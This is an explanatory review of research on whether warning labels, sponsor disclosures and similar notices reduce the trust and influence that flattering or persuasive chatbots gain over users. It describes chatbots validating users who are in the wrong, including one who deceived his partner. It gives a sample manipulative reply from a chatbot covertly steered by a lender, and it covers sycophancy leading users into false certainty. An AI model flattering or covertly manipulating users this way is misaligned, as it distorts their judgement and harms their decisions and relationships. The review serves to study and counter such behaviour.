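# Do user-side warnings about flattering or persuasive AI text change trust?

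## What counts as a warning, and what would it mean for one to work?

A user-side warning tells the reader something about AI-written text without changing the model or its output. It may be a banner above a chat window or a tag beside a single reply. Anyone can supply it, including the company that runs the chatbot, a regulator who requires it, or the maker of a browser extension. Interest in such warnings grew out of two worries: chatbots flatter their users, and whoever runs a chatbot can instruct it to persuade. In 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because the update had made the model too flattering, as The Decoder reports in *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize*. Legislative proposals on chatbots now include warning labels, according to *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026).

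The worry is greatest when people discuss their private lives with an AI. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) cites surveys in which nearly a third of American teenagers reported having "serious conversations" with an AI instead of a person, and nearly half of adults under 30 had asked one for relationship advice.

### Sycophancy, persuasion and manipulation

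Sycophancy is an AI system's tendency to agree with, praise or validate its user when this is not warranted. A chatbot that agrees with a correct statement is therefore not being sycophantic. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) counts agreement as sycophantic only if the user's claim is false and the model gives the right answer when asked neutrally. It treats praise of the user as a separate behaviour.

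That test needs a known correct answer, and personal advice has none. Cheng and colleagues therefore study what they call social sycophancy, the affirmation of a user's actions, perspectives and self-image. In their example, a user writes that she thinks she did something wrong, and the chatbot flatters her by disagreeing, saying she did what was right for her.

Here, persuasion means influence by reasons a person can weigh, and manipulation means influence that works by hiding its purpose or exploiting weaknesses in judgement. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) instead treats manipulation as one kind of persuasion and contrasts it with "rational persuasion", which has open goals and succeeds only if the evidence holds up when the listener examines it. The terms differ, but the distinction is much the same.

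A hypothetical example illustrates all three. A user tells a chatbot she plans to put her savings into a friend's café.

- A sycophantic reply: "What a generous plan. You have such good instincts about people."
- A persuasive reply: "I would put in less. You couldn't get the money back quickly, and you have no other savings."
- A manipulative reply, from a chatbot that a lender has quietly instructed to sell loans: "Your friend will remember who stood by her. Borrow the rest tonight, before she asks someone else."

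The persuasive reply gives her reasons she can check against her bank balance. The manipulative reply uses guilt and a deadline, and she does not know that a lender is behind it. Real cases are seldom this easy to tell apart. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that researchers disagree about how to distinguish harmful manipulation from legitimate influence.

Sycophancy and manipulation overlap, because people have long used flattery to get what they want. But a model can flatter with no scheme behind it. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, point out that the word historically meant calculated insincerity for personal gain, which assumes a human being with motives. This affects the choice of warning. A notice can disclose a chatbot's purpose when a lender has written its instructions, but there may be no purpose to disclose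 when the model flatters out of a habit it picked up in training.

### What flattery does to people who ask for advice

Cheng and colleagues first measured how often 11 models took the user's side. They used 3,027 general requests for advice, 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and 6,560 statements describing potentially harmful acts such as deceit or forgery. On the general requests, human advisers affirmed the user's action 39% of the time, while the models averaged about 87%, 48 percentage points higher. The Reddit posts were all ones where the community had ruled against the poster, so the human rate was zero. The models sided with the poster in 51% of these cases, but the rate varied widely between models. The Decoder gives 18% for Google's Gemini and 79% for Alibaba's Qwen. On the harmful acts, the models affirmed the user's action 47% of the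 time on average.

For the general requests and the harmful acts, these rates cover only replies that took an explicit side, and most replies did not. The median model's figure for general requests is based on 885 of 3,027 replies. The preprint, Cheng, Lee and colleagues' *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), includes a recount over all replies, in which two of the 11 models explicitly endorsed users less often than humans did and the other nine did so more often.

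Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University questioned the choice of human baseline in a letter to *Science*, quoted on the blog Simanaitis Says (2026). In *Social calibration of sycophantic AI—Response*, Cheng and colleagues conceded that any single human baseline is imperfect, but added that their results also held when the baseline was the judgements of paid online raters.

The models date from 2025 or earlier, but the same tendency appears in a newer one. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, tested GPT-5.4-mini with no special instructions and found that it agreed with users' stated views 71.7% of the time on one benchmark. Instructing it to put accuracy before agreement reduced that to 54.8%.

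Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined themselves as the wrongdoer in one of four Reddit disputes and read a single reply. In the third, 800 participants recalled a real quarrel of their own and discussed it with a chatbot for eight turns. After the live chat, people who had talked to the flattering model rated themselves about one point (25%) more "in the right" on a seven-point scale than those who had talked to the other model. Their willingness to apologise, make amends or change was half a point (10%) lower. The effects were larger in the two experiments with imagined disputes, where people's ratings of how right they were were 43% and 62% higher, and their willingness to repair things was 21% and 28% lower. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who had received the critical reply apologised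 or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received the flattering one.

The experiments cannot show exactly how much of this is due to flattery, because they compared a flattering chatbot with a critical one, and some of the difference comes from the criticism. In the live chat, the critical chatbot's instructions were to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral condition, and report that participants tended to read neutral replies as approval anyway.

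Participants also rated the flattering chatbot's replies 9 to 15% higher in quality, trusted it more, and were more willing to use it again, which gives developers little commercial reason to change it. Stanford University's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* reports that participants called both kinds of chatbot objective at the same rate, and infers that they could not tell when one was being overly agreeable.

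That inference is stronger than the evidence for it. The equal rates in the preprint come from free-text comments, in which 7% of people who met the flattering model and 8% of those who met the critical one happened to mention objectivity or fairness. Few people volunteer such a remark, so the match is weak evidence that they saw no difference. People do see a difference when researchers ask about it directly. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) had participants rate chatbots for uncritical agreement, obsequiousness and excitement, and they rated the highly sycophantic bots more than two standard deviations above the mild ones. People can therefore recognise flattery when told to look for it, as a warning would tell them to do, but whether looking protects them is an open question. Dan Jurafsky, the senior author of the *Science* paper, told Stanford that users already know that models flatter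 them, but not that the flattery makes them more self-centred and morally dogmatic.

### When flattery costs a chatbot trust

In *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, Sun and Wang (2026) separated the two parts of flattery, what a chatbot says and how warmly it says it. They had 224 Americans discuss driverless cars with one of four versions of a chatbot. It either came to agree with the participant or kept giving both sides, and it either used praise or kept a neutral tone. Participants then rated how authentic it seemed on a seven-point scale.

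| | Came round to the user's view | Kept to both sides |
|---|---|---|
| With praise | 3.55 | 4.03 |
| In a neutral tone | 4.09 | 3.71 |

The chatbot seemed fake when it both praised participants and agreed with them, and one participant called it a "yes man." Agreeing in a sober tone made it seem more genuine. One man who received this version decided that the bot agreed because he was making good points.

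The interaction is small (p = .033, about 2% of the variance), and the effect on trust is indirect, appearing in a statistical model in which the chatbot's behaviour alters perceived authenticity, which in turn alters trust. The conversations did not shift attitudes to driverless cars overall. In an exploratory count, initial opinions stayed the same or strengthened most often with the sober, agreeable version (72.9%), but Sun and Wang advise caution about the size and practical meaning of that pattern.

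Still, the result suggests that a warning might be useful for flattery that sounds like analysis. Gushing praise already puts some readers on their guard, but they miss this subtler kind, which ordinary chatbots produce. In one of Cheng and colleagues' scenarios, which Stanford quotes, a user had pretended to his girlfriend for two years that he was unemployed. The model replied that his actions, "while unconventional, seem to stem from a genuine desire" to understand the relationship.

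### Five kinds of warning

Designers have tried or proposed five kinds of warning. A standing label is a fixed notice that stays the same throughout a conversation. For example, Ibrahim and colleagues used a banner stating that the chatbot "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong". An intent disclosure states what the chatbot is meant to get the user to believe or do, and on whose behalf. A live annotation is a tag, highlight or alert attached to the particular reply that triggered it, as in the interface in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), which exposes manipulative tactics in chatbot text.

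The last two are warnings only in a loose sense, though they also leave the model unchanged. Prebunking, or inoculation, teaches people to recognise manipulation techniques before they meet them. Cognitive forcing makes users pause, answer a question or commit to a judgement before they can continue.

The user with the café might meet any of them:

| Kind | What she would see | What its supplier must know |
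|---|---|---|
| Standing label | A banner: "This chatbot may agree with you even when you are wrong" | How such chatbots tend to behave |
| Intent disclosure | "A lender pays for this assistant and wants you to borrow" | Who instructs the chatbot, and why |
| Live annotation | A tag reading "false deadline" on the reply that urges her to borrow tonight | What this reply is doing, within seconds |
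| Prebunking | A short lesson on guilt and false deadlines, some time before the chat | Which techniques she is likely to meet |
| Cognitive forcing | A box asking for her own view of the plan before the reply opens | When a pause is worth the annoyance |

The right-hand column explains much of the difference between them. A standing label is easy to provide because it requires no knowledge of the conversation, but for the same reason it cannot show her which reply to doubt. It would appear above both the flattery and the sensible advice to invest less. A live annotation can single out the bad reply, but only if a detector has classified the reply correctly. A disclosure of intent depends on someone who knows the intent and is willing to publish it, and a lender who hides his instructions is unlikely to do so.

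### Four things a warning might change

A claim that a warning "works" can mean at least four things, and researchers often run them together.

The first is noticing the warning. Users can't respond to a warning they never read, so a trial may find no effect only because participants ignored it. Researchers can check this by asking participants afterwards what the warning said.

Perception is how users rate the chatbot's objectivity, its honesty and the quality of its replies. It is easy to measure with questionnaires. Cheng and colleagues used a standard trust scale from 0 to 7, with separate scores for belief in the chatbot's competence and belief in its integrity.

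Influence is how far the chatbot moves users' beliefs, intentions or choices. In the quarrel experiments, this meant how right participants thought they were and how willing they were to make amends. Influence can stay the same even when users trust the chatbot less. In one experiment, Cheng and colleagues told half the participants that a reply came from a person and half that it came from an AI, though the wording was identical. Those who believed an AI had written it trusted it less and rated it lower, but it swayed them just as much. Ibrahim and colleagues' banners, which named the flattery outright, likewise lowered ratings without reliably reducing influence. Participants in the Cheng experiment who saw their adviser as more objective did respond more strongly to flattery, but this is a correlation and doesn't show that changing users' perception would change the chatbot's influence.

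A warning should improve calibration, the match in each case between how much people rely on a source and how reliable it is. Reducing the source's influence is not always good. If the chatbot tells the café investor to keep some savings back, a warning that makes her dismiss the advice has harmed her.

How much people say they trust a chatbot can differ greatly from how much its accuracy warrants. Naveed and Fain gave GPT-5.4-mini different instructions and then challenged its answers to factual questions over several turns. The version told to put accuracy first finished with 81.9% of answers right, compared with 59.6% for the version with no such instruction. Yet participants rated the more accurate version less trustworthy, less respectful and less satisfying to use. They had not seen the factual test, having instead discussed policy questions or drafted emails with the chatbot. Still,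 a researcher who relied on their trust ratings to choose the better adviser would have picked the less accurate version.

### Distrust and good judgement

Signal detection theory, a standard tool in the psychology of perception, helps distinguish readers who judge content more accurately from those who are only more suspicious of it. It separately measures discrimination, which is the ability to tell sound content from unsound content, and response bias, which is a general tendency to accept or reject content regardless of its quality.

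In a hypothetical example, a user reads 100 chatbot replies, of which 70 are sound and 30 unsound. Without a warning, she accepts 63 of the sound replies and 24 of the unsound ones, so she judges 69 correctly (the 63 sound replies she accepts and the 6 unsound ones she rejects). One kind of warning would only make her more distrustful, and so readier to reject any reply, while another would make her better at telling sound replies from unsound ones.

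| | Sound replies accepted (of 70) | Unsound replies accepted (of 30) | Correct judgements (of 100) | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | 63 | 24 | 69 | 0.44 |
| Warning that breeds distrust | 49 | 16 | 63 | 0.44 |
| Warning that sharpens judgement | 61 | 16 | 75 | 1.05 |

The last column, d′ (read "d-prime"), measures discrimination. It is a difference between two z-scores:

d′ = z(share of sound replies accepted) − z(share of unsound replies accepted)

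A z-score converts a share into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. A share of 50% becomes 0, 80% becomes 0.84, and 90% becomes 1.28. Without a warning, the user accepts 90% of sound replies and 80% of unsound ones, so her d′ is 1.28 − 0.84 = 0.44. If she accepted both kinds equally often, her d′ would be 0, no matter how trusting or suspicious she was.

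The distrustful user accepts 70% of the sound replies and 53% of the unsound ones. Her d′ is 0.52 − 0.08 = 0.44, the same as before, so only her threshold has changed, not her ability to tell sound replies from unsound ones. Because most of the replies were sound, she now rejects 14 more sound replies and 8 more unsound ones. The sharpened user accepts 87% of the sound replies and 53% of the unsound ones, so her d′ is 1.13 − 0.08 = 1.05. She avoids the same 8 unsound replies but loses only 2 sound ones.

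Several common ways of testing a warning would miss this. The worse warning reduces the number of replies she accepts from 87 to 65, and the better one reduces it to 77, so her trust scores on a questionnaire would probably fall with both, and further with the worse one. Both warnings cut the number of unsound replies she accepts from 24 to 16, so an experiment that showed people only bad advice would find no difference between them. Ibrahim and colleagues gave every participant the same flattering model, which is a sensible way to test whether labels weaken flattery but cannot show whether the labels would also put people off good advice.

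Even comparing average trust with average reliability is misleading. Seventy per cent of the replies are sound. The distrustful user accepts 65% of all replies and the sharpened user accepts 77%, so the distrustful user looks better calibrated on average, even though she rejects sound replies when she should be rejecting unsound ones.

Blanket distrust helps when most of what a person reads is unsound. If the mix is reversed to 30 sound replies and 70 unsound, with the same acceptance rates, the unwarned user gets 41 right and the distrustful one about 54. So a label that only makes people more suspicious, with the same wording and the same fall in trust, could help users of a chatbot whose replies are mostly unsound and hurt users of one whose replies are mostly sound.

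A drop in trust alone does not show that users have become better calibrated. To show that, researchers have to mix sound replies with unsound ones and know which are which. They can do this with factual questions, but usually not with personal advice, such as how to handle a quarrel with a sister. Flattery has caused the most concern in personal advice, so experiments there mostly measure how people feel about the chatbot and what they intend to do after reading its reply.

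## Do warnings that a chatbot flatters its users weaken its influence?

In the most direct test of a standing label against flattery, Ibrahim and colleagues put banners above a chatbot that always took the user's side. The banners made people think less of the chatbot, but whether they also weakened its influence is less certain than the paper's title implies.

### Three banners over one flattering chatbot

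Ibrahim and colleagues recruited 2,800 people through the paid-study website Prolific and analysed answers from 2,610. Each person had experienced a quarrel like one of four the researchers described, such as one about excluding someone or getting involved in someone else's business. They discussed their quarrel for eight turns with a November 2024 version of GPT-4o. The researchers instructed the model to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and not to suggest any action, such as apologising, unless the user asked about it.

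The researchers randomly assigned people to one of four versions of the chat window. One had no banner, and the other three kept a banner on screen for the whole conversation. The AI banner read "This chatbot is AI, not human", the kind of notice that recent legislative proposals focus on. The sycophancy banner identified the chatbot as AI and added, "It may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong." The impact banner repeated all of that and added that research had found such agreement to harm users' relationships and well-being.

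The AI banner had no detectable effect on any measure. This fits Cheng and colleagues' earlier finding that people who believed a reply came from an AI followed it as readily as those who believed a person had written it. The two explicit banners did lower people's opinion of the chatbot. The figures below are Cohen's d, the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation.

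| Rating of the chatbot | Sycophancy banner | Impact banner |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in its integrity | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Trust in its competence | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Objectivity | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Likelihood of using it again | −0.15 | −0.11 |
| Quality of its replies | no significant change | −0.14 |
| Feeling understood, validated and cared for | no significant change | no significant change |

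These effects are small. The largest in the table, a drop in trust in the chatbot's integrity, has a d of −0.18, which puts the average person who saw the banner at about the 43rd percentile of trust among people who saw none. Some of the other effects only just reach statistical significance. For example, the sycophancy banner's reduction of trust in the chatbot's competence has a p-value of 0.049 and would not be significant after a correction for the number of comparisons.

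The p-values for the impact banner look too small. With about 650 people in each group, a difference of 0.11 should give a p-value near 0.05. The sycophancy banner's figures roughly match that, but the paper gives p-values of about 0.01 for differences of the same size with the impact banner. The fall in trust in the chatbot's integrity is large enough to remain significant after a recalculation, but the falls in perceived competence and objectivity end up close to the significance threshold for both banners.

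### How firm is the finding of no influence?

Ibrahim and colleagues measured influence with two seven-point ratings. Participants rated how far they had been in the right, and how much they agreed that they should apologise, do something to make things better, or change something about themselves. None of the banners significantly changed either rating.

A nonsignificant result can mean either that a banner has no effect or that the experiment was too small to detect one. The researchers therefore decided in advance to count a banner as ineffective only if the whole 95% confidence interval lay below d = 0.15, the smallest improvement they considered worth caring about. Positive numbers in the table are improvements, meaning that people felt less in the right or were more willing to repair the relationship.

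| Banner | Felt less in the right | More willing to repair |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 0.05 (−0.06 to 0.15) | 0.03 (−0.08 to 0.14) |
| Sycophancy | 0.08 (−0.03 to 0.19) | 0.06 (−0.05 to 0.17) |
| Impact | 0.09 (−0.02 to 0.20) | −0.01 (−0.12 to 0.09) |

Of the four results for the explicit banners, only the impact banner's effect on willingness to repair passes the test. The sycophancy banner fails on both ratings, with intervals that reach 0.19 and 0.17, and the impact banner fails on rightness, with an interval that reaches 0.20. The abstract's claim that the label "does not reliably reduce" the influence of flattery is accurate. The statement elsewhere in the paper that none of the labels reduced people's susceptibility is stronger than these results support.

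The experiment was unlikely to give a clearer result because its groups were too small. At this size, the margin of error is about 0.11 either way, so the researchers could judge a banner ineffective only if its estimated effect was about 0.04 or less. They would have needed about 2,450 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true effect of 0.08. They could also have gained precision by asking participants how right they felt before the chat as well as after it, because people bring very different quarrels and degrees of guilt.

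The contrast between perception and influence is also weaker than it first appears. The sycophancy banner significantly lowered perceived objectivity, by 0.11, and lowered people's sense of being in the right by 0.08, which wasn't significant. These estimates differ by only 0.03 and each has a margin of error of 0.11, so the difference isn't evidence that the banner affected one and not the other. Willingness to repair provides stronger evidence of a real gap, at least under the impact banner, which lowered trust in the chatbot's integrity by 0.16 but didn't raise willingness to repair at all.

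Any benefit that the experiment missed must be modest. If the ratings of rightness had a standard deviation of 1.5 to 2 points, as is ordinary on a seven-point scale, the largest benefit within the interval would be 0.3 to 0.4 of a point. In the live chats run by Cheng and colleagues, flattery raised the same rating by about a point, although the comparison was with a chatbot that criticised the user. A banner costs almost nothing to display, so some regulators might accept an improvement that small. Ibrahim and colleagues reasonably worry that a banner would also give people a false sense of protection, but none of their main measures covered how protected people felt.

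Ibrahim and colleagues cite one other trial with a similar result. By their account, Marvel and Ju's *Inoculating citizens against sycophancy in large language models* (2026) found that warning labels did not reduce the overconfidence that flattering AI produces in political discussions.

### How much influence was there to remove?

Everyone in the banner experiment talked to the same flattering chatbot. Without a comparison group that used a non-flattering one, the experiment can't show how much flattery increased trust or influence, or what share of either increase the explicit banners removed. The paper nevertheless describes these banners as offsetting the inflated trust. The researchers relied on earlier experiments to establish that such a chatbot sways people in quarrels. Those experiments are good evidence, but the size of the effect depends heavily on what the flattering chatbot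 is compared with.

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) has a design that would have helped to test warning banners. It mainly compares a chatbot that affirms the user's views with a neutral one that presents several perspectives without agreeing or disagreeing, and two of its studies add a chatbot that challenges the user. A trial that put banners over all three could measure how far each banner moved the results for the affirming chatbot towards those for the neutral one, and whether it also made people ignore the neutral chatbot.

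Outside personal quarrels, flattering advice sometimes moves people away from what they already thought. Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, gave 1,500 participants AI advice on 30 decisions. The model was measurably sycophantic, using flattering language and offering more considerations on the side the participant already favoured. On average, the advice still moved choices away from people's first leanings. The vast majority of experts in an accompanying survey had predicted the opposite. Making the model more sycophantic weakened this effect, but the information in the advice generally outweighed the flattery.

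If a warning had made Schwardmann's participants ignore the chatbot, they would have avoided the flattery but also missed the information, and ended up closer to where they started. Participants in the banner experiment would have missed less by ignoring the chatbot, because it was instructed to side with the user throughout.

The evidence from political discussion is less clear. Naveed and Fain had 200 people discuss content moderation, the four-day week and a ban on single-use plastics with one of four versions of a chatbot, ranging from one told to put accuracy first to one told to agree whatever the facts. How often people changed their opinions did not differ significantly between the versions, but with only about 50 people per version, the experiment could easily have missed a difference. People who talked to the accuracy-first version were more likely than those who talked to the unmodified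 model to end up less confident in their opinions. This suggests that researchers should measure certainty as well as opinion, since flattery may make people surer of a view without changing it.

### Why people might doubt a flatterer and still follow it

If the gap between perception and influence is real, one explanation is that flattery doesn't need to be believed to work. Ibrahim and colleagues cite work on flattery between people, Chan and Sengupta's *Insincere flattery actually works* (2010), as evidence that a compliment keeps shaping behaviour even after its target has recognised it as insincere. On this view, a banner convinces the reader that the chatbot is flattering her, but this doesn't undo the pleasure of the compliment, either because the realisation comes too late or because the pleasure comes from a separate mental process.

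Or she may accept the warning but think it applies to other people, which psychologists call the third-person effect. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that a general warning may fail for this reason, as health campaigns do when people don't feel personally at risk. The wording of their banner makes it easy for users to exempt themselves, because it said the chatbot may agree with them "even when you are wrong". Someone who is sure she was right about her sister will think this describes other people's conversations.

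A user may even take the agreement as earned, like the man in Sun and Wang's experiment who put it down to his own good points. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies in which some users who noticed the flattery became more sceptical, while others accepted it as valid or even welcome. One user in those studies said the chatbot was "manipulating you, just not in a bad way".

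Ibrahim and colleagues' first explanation is that a banner addresses a reader's considered opinion of the chatbot, whereas flattery may work by making her feel understood. Neither explicit banner measurably reduced that feeling, which fits the explanation but falls well short of proving it. The estimates for feeling understood were within 0.07 of zero, but with a margin of error of about 0.11, they don't rule out a drop as large as the ones in competence and objectivity. Even if the feeling truly stayed the same, that wouldn't show that it was what swayed people.

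Some evidence counts against the simplest version of the emotional account. Cheng and colleagues varied the tone of their chatbot's replies between warm and machine-like. The Decoder reports that this made no significant difference to how far people blamed themselves or how willing they were to resolve the conflict, though it moderately affected their moral trust in the model. So warmth alone doesn't seem to explain the influence. But an impersonal reply can still make someone feel understood if it tells her she was right, so the result doesn't show whether people respond to being validated or to the arguments in their favour.

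Ibrahim and colleagues also say a label could backfire, because people who think they understand how a system works may rely on it more. Their results give this little support. For the explicit banners, the intervals for rightness extend at most 0.03 in the harmful direction, so the banners are unlikely to have made people noticeably more convinced that they were in the right.

### Flattery as a biased sample of evidence

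All these explanations depend on some weakness in the reader, such as vanity or a need for comfort. Two mathematical models show that a reader without these weaknesses can still be misled, because a flatterer controls which evidence she sees. The models also show what she would gain from being warned about the flattery.

Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, imagine a user who reasons perfectly by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising beliefs from evidence. She sees some initial data, settles on a hypothesis, and tells the chatbot about it. An unbiased chatbot would ignore her hypothesis and answer with examples drawn from the world as it is. With enough examples, she would come to believe whichever hypothesis matched the world best.

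A sycophantic chatbot draws its examples from h* instead. It shows her the things she would expect to see if she were right. She doesn't know this, so she treats each example d₁ as fresh evidence and updates as usual:

p(h | d₀, d₁) = p(d₁ | h) p(h | d₀) / Z(d₁), where Z(d₁) = Σₕ p(d₁ | h) p(h | d₀)

Batista and Griffiths find where this leads on average by weighting each possible outcome by its probability. The chance that users see a particular example, across all the hypotheses they might have named, is Σ p(d₁ | h*) p(h* | d₀). This sum equals Z(d₁), so the two cancel, leaving p(h | d₀), the belief from before the conversation. If 20 of 100 such users begin with the right hypothesis, about 20 will still have it after any number of rounds. But nearly all 100 will have become more certain, because each has been collecting examples that fit her own guess.

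The researchers tested this on 557 people with a version of a classic puzzle. Participants saw the numbers 2, 4, 6 and had to work out the rule behind them, which was that all three numbers are even. In each of three rounds, they told an AI their current guess and how sure they were, and it gave them another sequence.

| What the AI did | Found the rule | Change in confidence (100-point scale) |
|---|---|---|
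| Gave random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| Gave sequences that contradicted the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Gave sequences that fitted the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| Behaved as GPT-5.1 does by default | 5.9% | +5.4 |

Of the participants who used a fifth version, told to be agreeable and make people feel intelligent, 11.8% found the rule. The ordinary model, which had no instructions to flatter, did about as badly as one told to confirm people's guesses. The measured drop in confidence in the random-number group may be somewhat inaccurate, because 16.1% of that group never gave a final rating, compared with 1.8% of the group whose guesses the AI confirmed.

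Batista and Griffiths did not test a warning, but their model implies what a perfect one would do. A user who knows that the chatbot builds its examples from her own guess will realise that she would have seen the same examples whatever the truth was. The examples are then no evidence, and she should stay exactly as confident as she was. A warning could therefore prevent false certainty, but it couldn't help her find the rule, because it wouldn't show her any of the sequences that the chatbot had left out.

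### What an ideally rational user gains from knowing

Real chatbots mix flattery with honest answers, which makes the user's task harder. Chandra and colleagues modelled this mix to study "delusional spiralling", in which long conversations with a chatbot leave people convinced of outlandish things. They describe Eugene Torres, an accountant who came to believe that he was trapped in a false universe, and Allan Brooks, who believed that he had made a fundamental mathematical discovery. Chat transcripts show that both men came to suspect their chatbots of flattering them, but both kept spiralling.

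In the model, a user wonders whether vaccines are safe. They are, but she begins at 50/50. Each round has four steps:

1. She voices an opinion, picking "safe" or "dangerous" as often as she currently believes each.
2. The chatbot privately draws two relevant facts. Each has a 60% chance of pointing towards safety and a 40% chance of pointing towards danger.
3. The chatbot replies. If it is being impartial, it picks one of its facts at random and reports it truthfully. If it is being sycophantic, it reports whatever best supports the opinion she has just voiced, and makes something up if it has to.
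4. She updates her belief by Bayes' rule.

Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each of 11 values of π, which sets how often the chatbot is sycophantic, from 0 (never) to 1 (always). They counted how often the simulated user became at least 99% sure that vaccines are dangerous. A user who trusts the chatbot needs only twelve more replies pointing towards danger than towards safety to become that sure, because each extra reply multiplies the odds by 1.5.

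With an impartial chatbot, this almost never happened. The rate rose with π, the share of replies that were sycophantic, and was significantly higher even when that share was one in ten. At π = 1 the rate reached one half, because the chatbot then fed back whichever opinion the user happened to voice first.

Forbidding the chatbot to invent things reduced the problem but did not remove it. In the model, the chatbot has two true facts to choose from, and each has a 40% chance of suggesting that vaccines are dangerous. When the user says they are dangerous, the chatbot can back her up if at least one fact points that way, which happens 64% of the time (1 − 0.6 × 0.6). An impartial chatbot would do so 40% of the time. When she says vaccines are safe, a fully sycophantic chatbot gives her a fact pointing towards danger only if both facts do, which happens 16% of the time. If she is more than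 about 71% convinced of the danger, she voices it so often that most of the replies support it, and her belief becomes less accurate even though every fact she receives is true.

Chandra and colleagues then gave the user a thorough warning. She knows exactly how a sycophantic chatbot chooses its replies and is unsure only how often it flatters her (π). In each round she revises her beliefs about vaccines and about π together. If the chatbot's answers keep following her own opinions, she concludes that it is flattering her and gives its answers less weight.

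The warning made spiralling much rarer at every level of π. On average, the user correctly estimated how sycophantic the chatbot was. When it flattered her nearly all the time, she noticed quickly and stayed close to 50/50 on whether vaccines were safe, so she avoided a false belief but didn't learn the answer.

The informed user remained at some risk from a chatbot that flattered moderately. Her rate of spiralling was significantly above that of a user with an impartial chatbot when π, the share of replies that flatter, was between 0.1 and 0.5, and it fell again from 0.6 upwards. A chatbot that is honest half the time is still informative, so she gives its replies some weight, including the flattering ones. A flattering chatbot that stuck to true facts was more dangerous for her than one that made things up. Chandra and colleagues suspect that selective truths are harder to detect, since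 a run of one-sided facts could easily be chance.

They compare her position to a result in economics called Bayesian persuasion, in which a prosecutor sways a judge who knows exactly what the prosecutor is doing. Suppose 30 of 100 defendants are guilty, and the judge convicts anyone who is at least as likely to be guilty as innocent. With no further evidence, he convicts nobody. The prosecutor chooses a forensic test that comes out positive for all 30 guilty defendants and for 30 of the 70 innocent ones. A positive result means a 50% chance of guilt, so the judge convicts all 60 people who test positive. Knowing how the test works doesn't help him spare the 30 innocent people among them, because the test result is still the best information he has.

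Like the judge, however, the informed user isn't fooled on average. If she starts undecided and understands the chatbot correctly, her chance of ever becoming 99% sure of the falsehood is at most 1 in 99, averaged over all the levels of flattery she considered possible. This follows from Ville's inequality, which also implies that a gambler who starts with £1 and makes only fair bets, without borrowing, has at most a 1 in 99 chance of ever holding £99. The remaining danger is therefore in rare cases, which Chandra and colleagues take seriously because so many people use chatbots, and even 0.1% of a billion users is a million people.

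They regard their ideal user as an upper limit on how well real people could resist the chatbot's influence. She knows exactly how the chatbot flatters and never miscalculates, which makes her far better equipped in that respect than anyone who has only read a warning banner. But she can learn about vaccines only from the chatbot. Real people can ask a doctor, and a warning that prompts them to do so could achieve more than the model allows.

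The model doesn't fully explain the banner experiment either. Ibrahim and colleagues' chatbot sided with the user every time, which is the kind of flattery an informed, rational user catches most easily. Yet after a warning and eight turns of constant agreement, participants changed their minds only slightly, if at all. Perhaps the belief that the praise was earned explains this. Constant agreement is suspicious only to someone who thinks an honest adviser would sometimes have objected. A user who is certain that she treated her sister fairly expects an honest adviser to agree with her throughout, so she can't tell from the agreement whether she is being flattered.

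### Why a warning may work better against an opponent

General warnings can reduce a chatbot's influence in other circumstances. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) told people before a political conversation that chatbots can have motives and can present information selectively. Across two experiments with 3,208 Americans, such warnings cut the change in people's attitudes by 48% (confidence interval 37% to 59%), but did not significantly reduce their trust in generative AI as a whole. The banners had almost the opposite effect, though that experiment measured trust in one chatbot.

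The two experiments differ in many ways, including topic and wording, and Orchinik and Rand measured attitudes before and after the chat. The most important difference is probably which side the chatbot took. In the political experiments, it argued against the participant's own position, except with people who began near the middle of the scale. Someone who decides to discount an opponent goes back to what she thought before. Discounting a flatterer is harder because the flatterer has been repeating what she already thought. To resist, she has to come up with the case against herself, and none of the three banners prompted her to do this or described what the other person in the quarrel might say.

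## Does disclosing a sponsor or a persuasive purpose weaken persuasion?

A campaign or shop that writes a chatbot's instructions has a purpose that a notice could reveal. Advertisers have had to publish such notices for decades, and psychologists have studied how readers respond to them. Researchers have now tested similar notices for chatbots, with seemingly contradictory results. Warning shoppers that a chatbot was promoting certain books made little measurable difference to what they chose, but showing people a card with a political chatbot's instructions roughly halved the chatbot's effect on their opinions.

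### What a "sponsored" label is for

Most research on disclosure starts from the persuasion knowledge model, which Marian Friestad and Peter Wright published in 1994. Persuasion knowledge is what people know about who tries to persuade them, how they do it and how to cope with it. According to *This Post Is Sponsored* (Boerman, Willemsen and Van Der Aa, 2017), children first learn to tell advertisements from programmes. Later they understand that advertisers want something from them, learn the common tactics and start to defend themselves. Adults have most of this knowledge but still have to apply it to a particular message, and a label can prompt them to do so.

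Suppose a singer posts a photo of a face cream she loves, with the word "Sponsored" above it. For the label to affect a fan, several things have to happen in turn:

1. The fan notices the label.
2. She recognises the post as an attempt to persuade her. Friestad and Wright call this a change of meaning, because what looked like a friendly remark is now a sales tactic.
3. She judges whether the tactic is fair, and may start to distrust the post.
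4. She decides what to do about it. She might argue back in her head, ignore the post, or buy the cream anyway because she needs some.

The last possibility matters. Friestad and Wright did not assume that people who see through a sales pitch will resist it.

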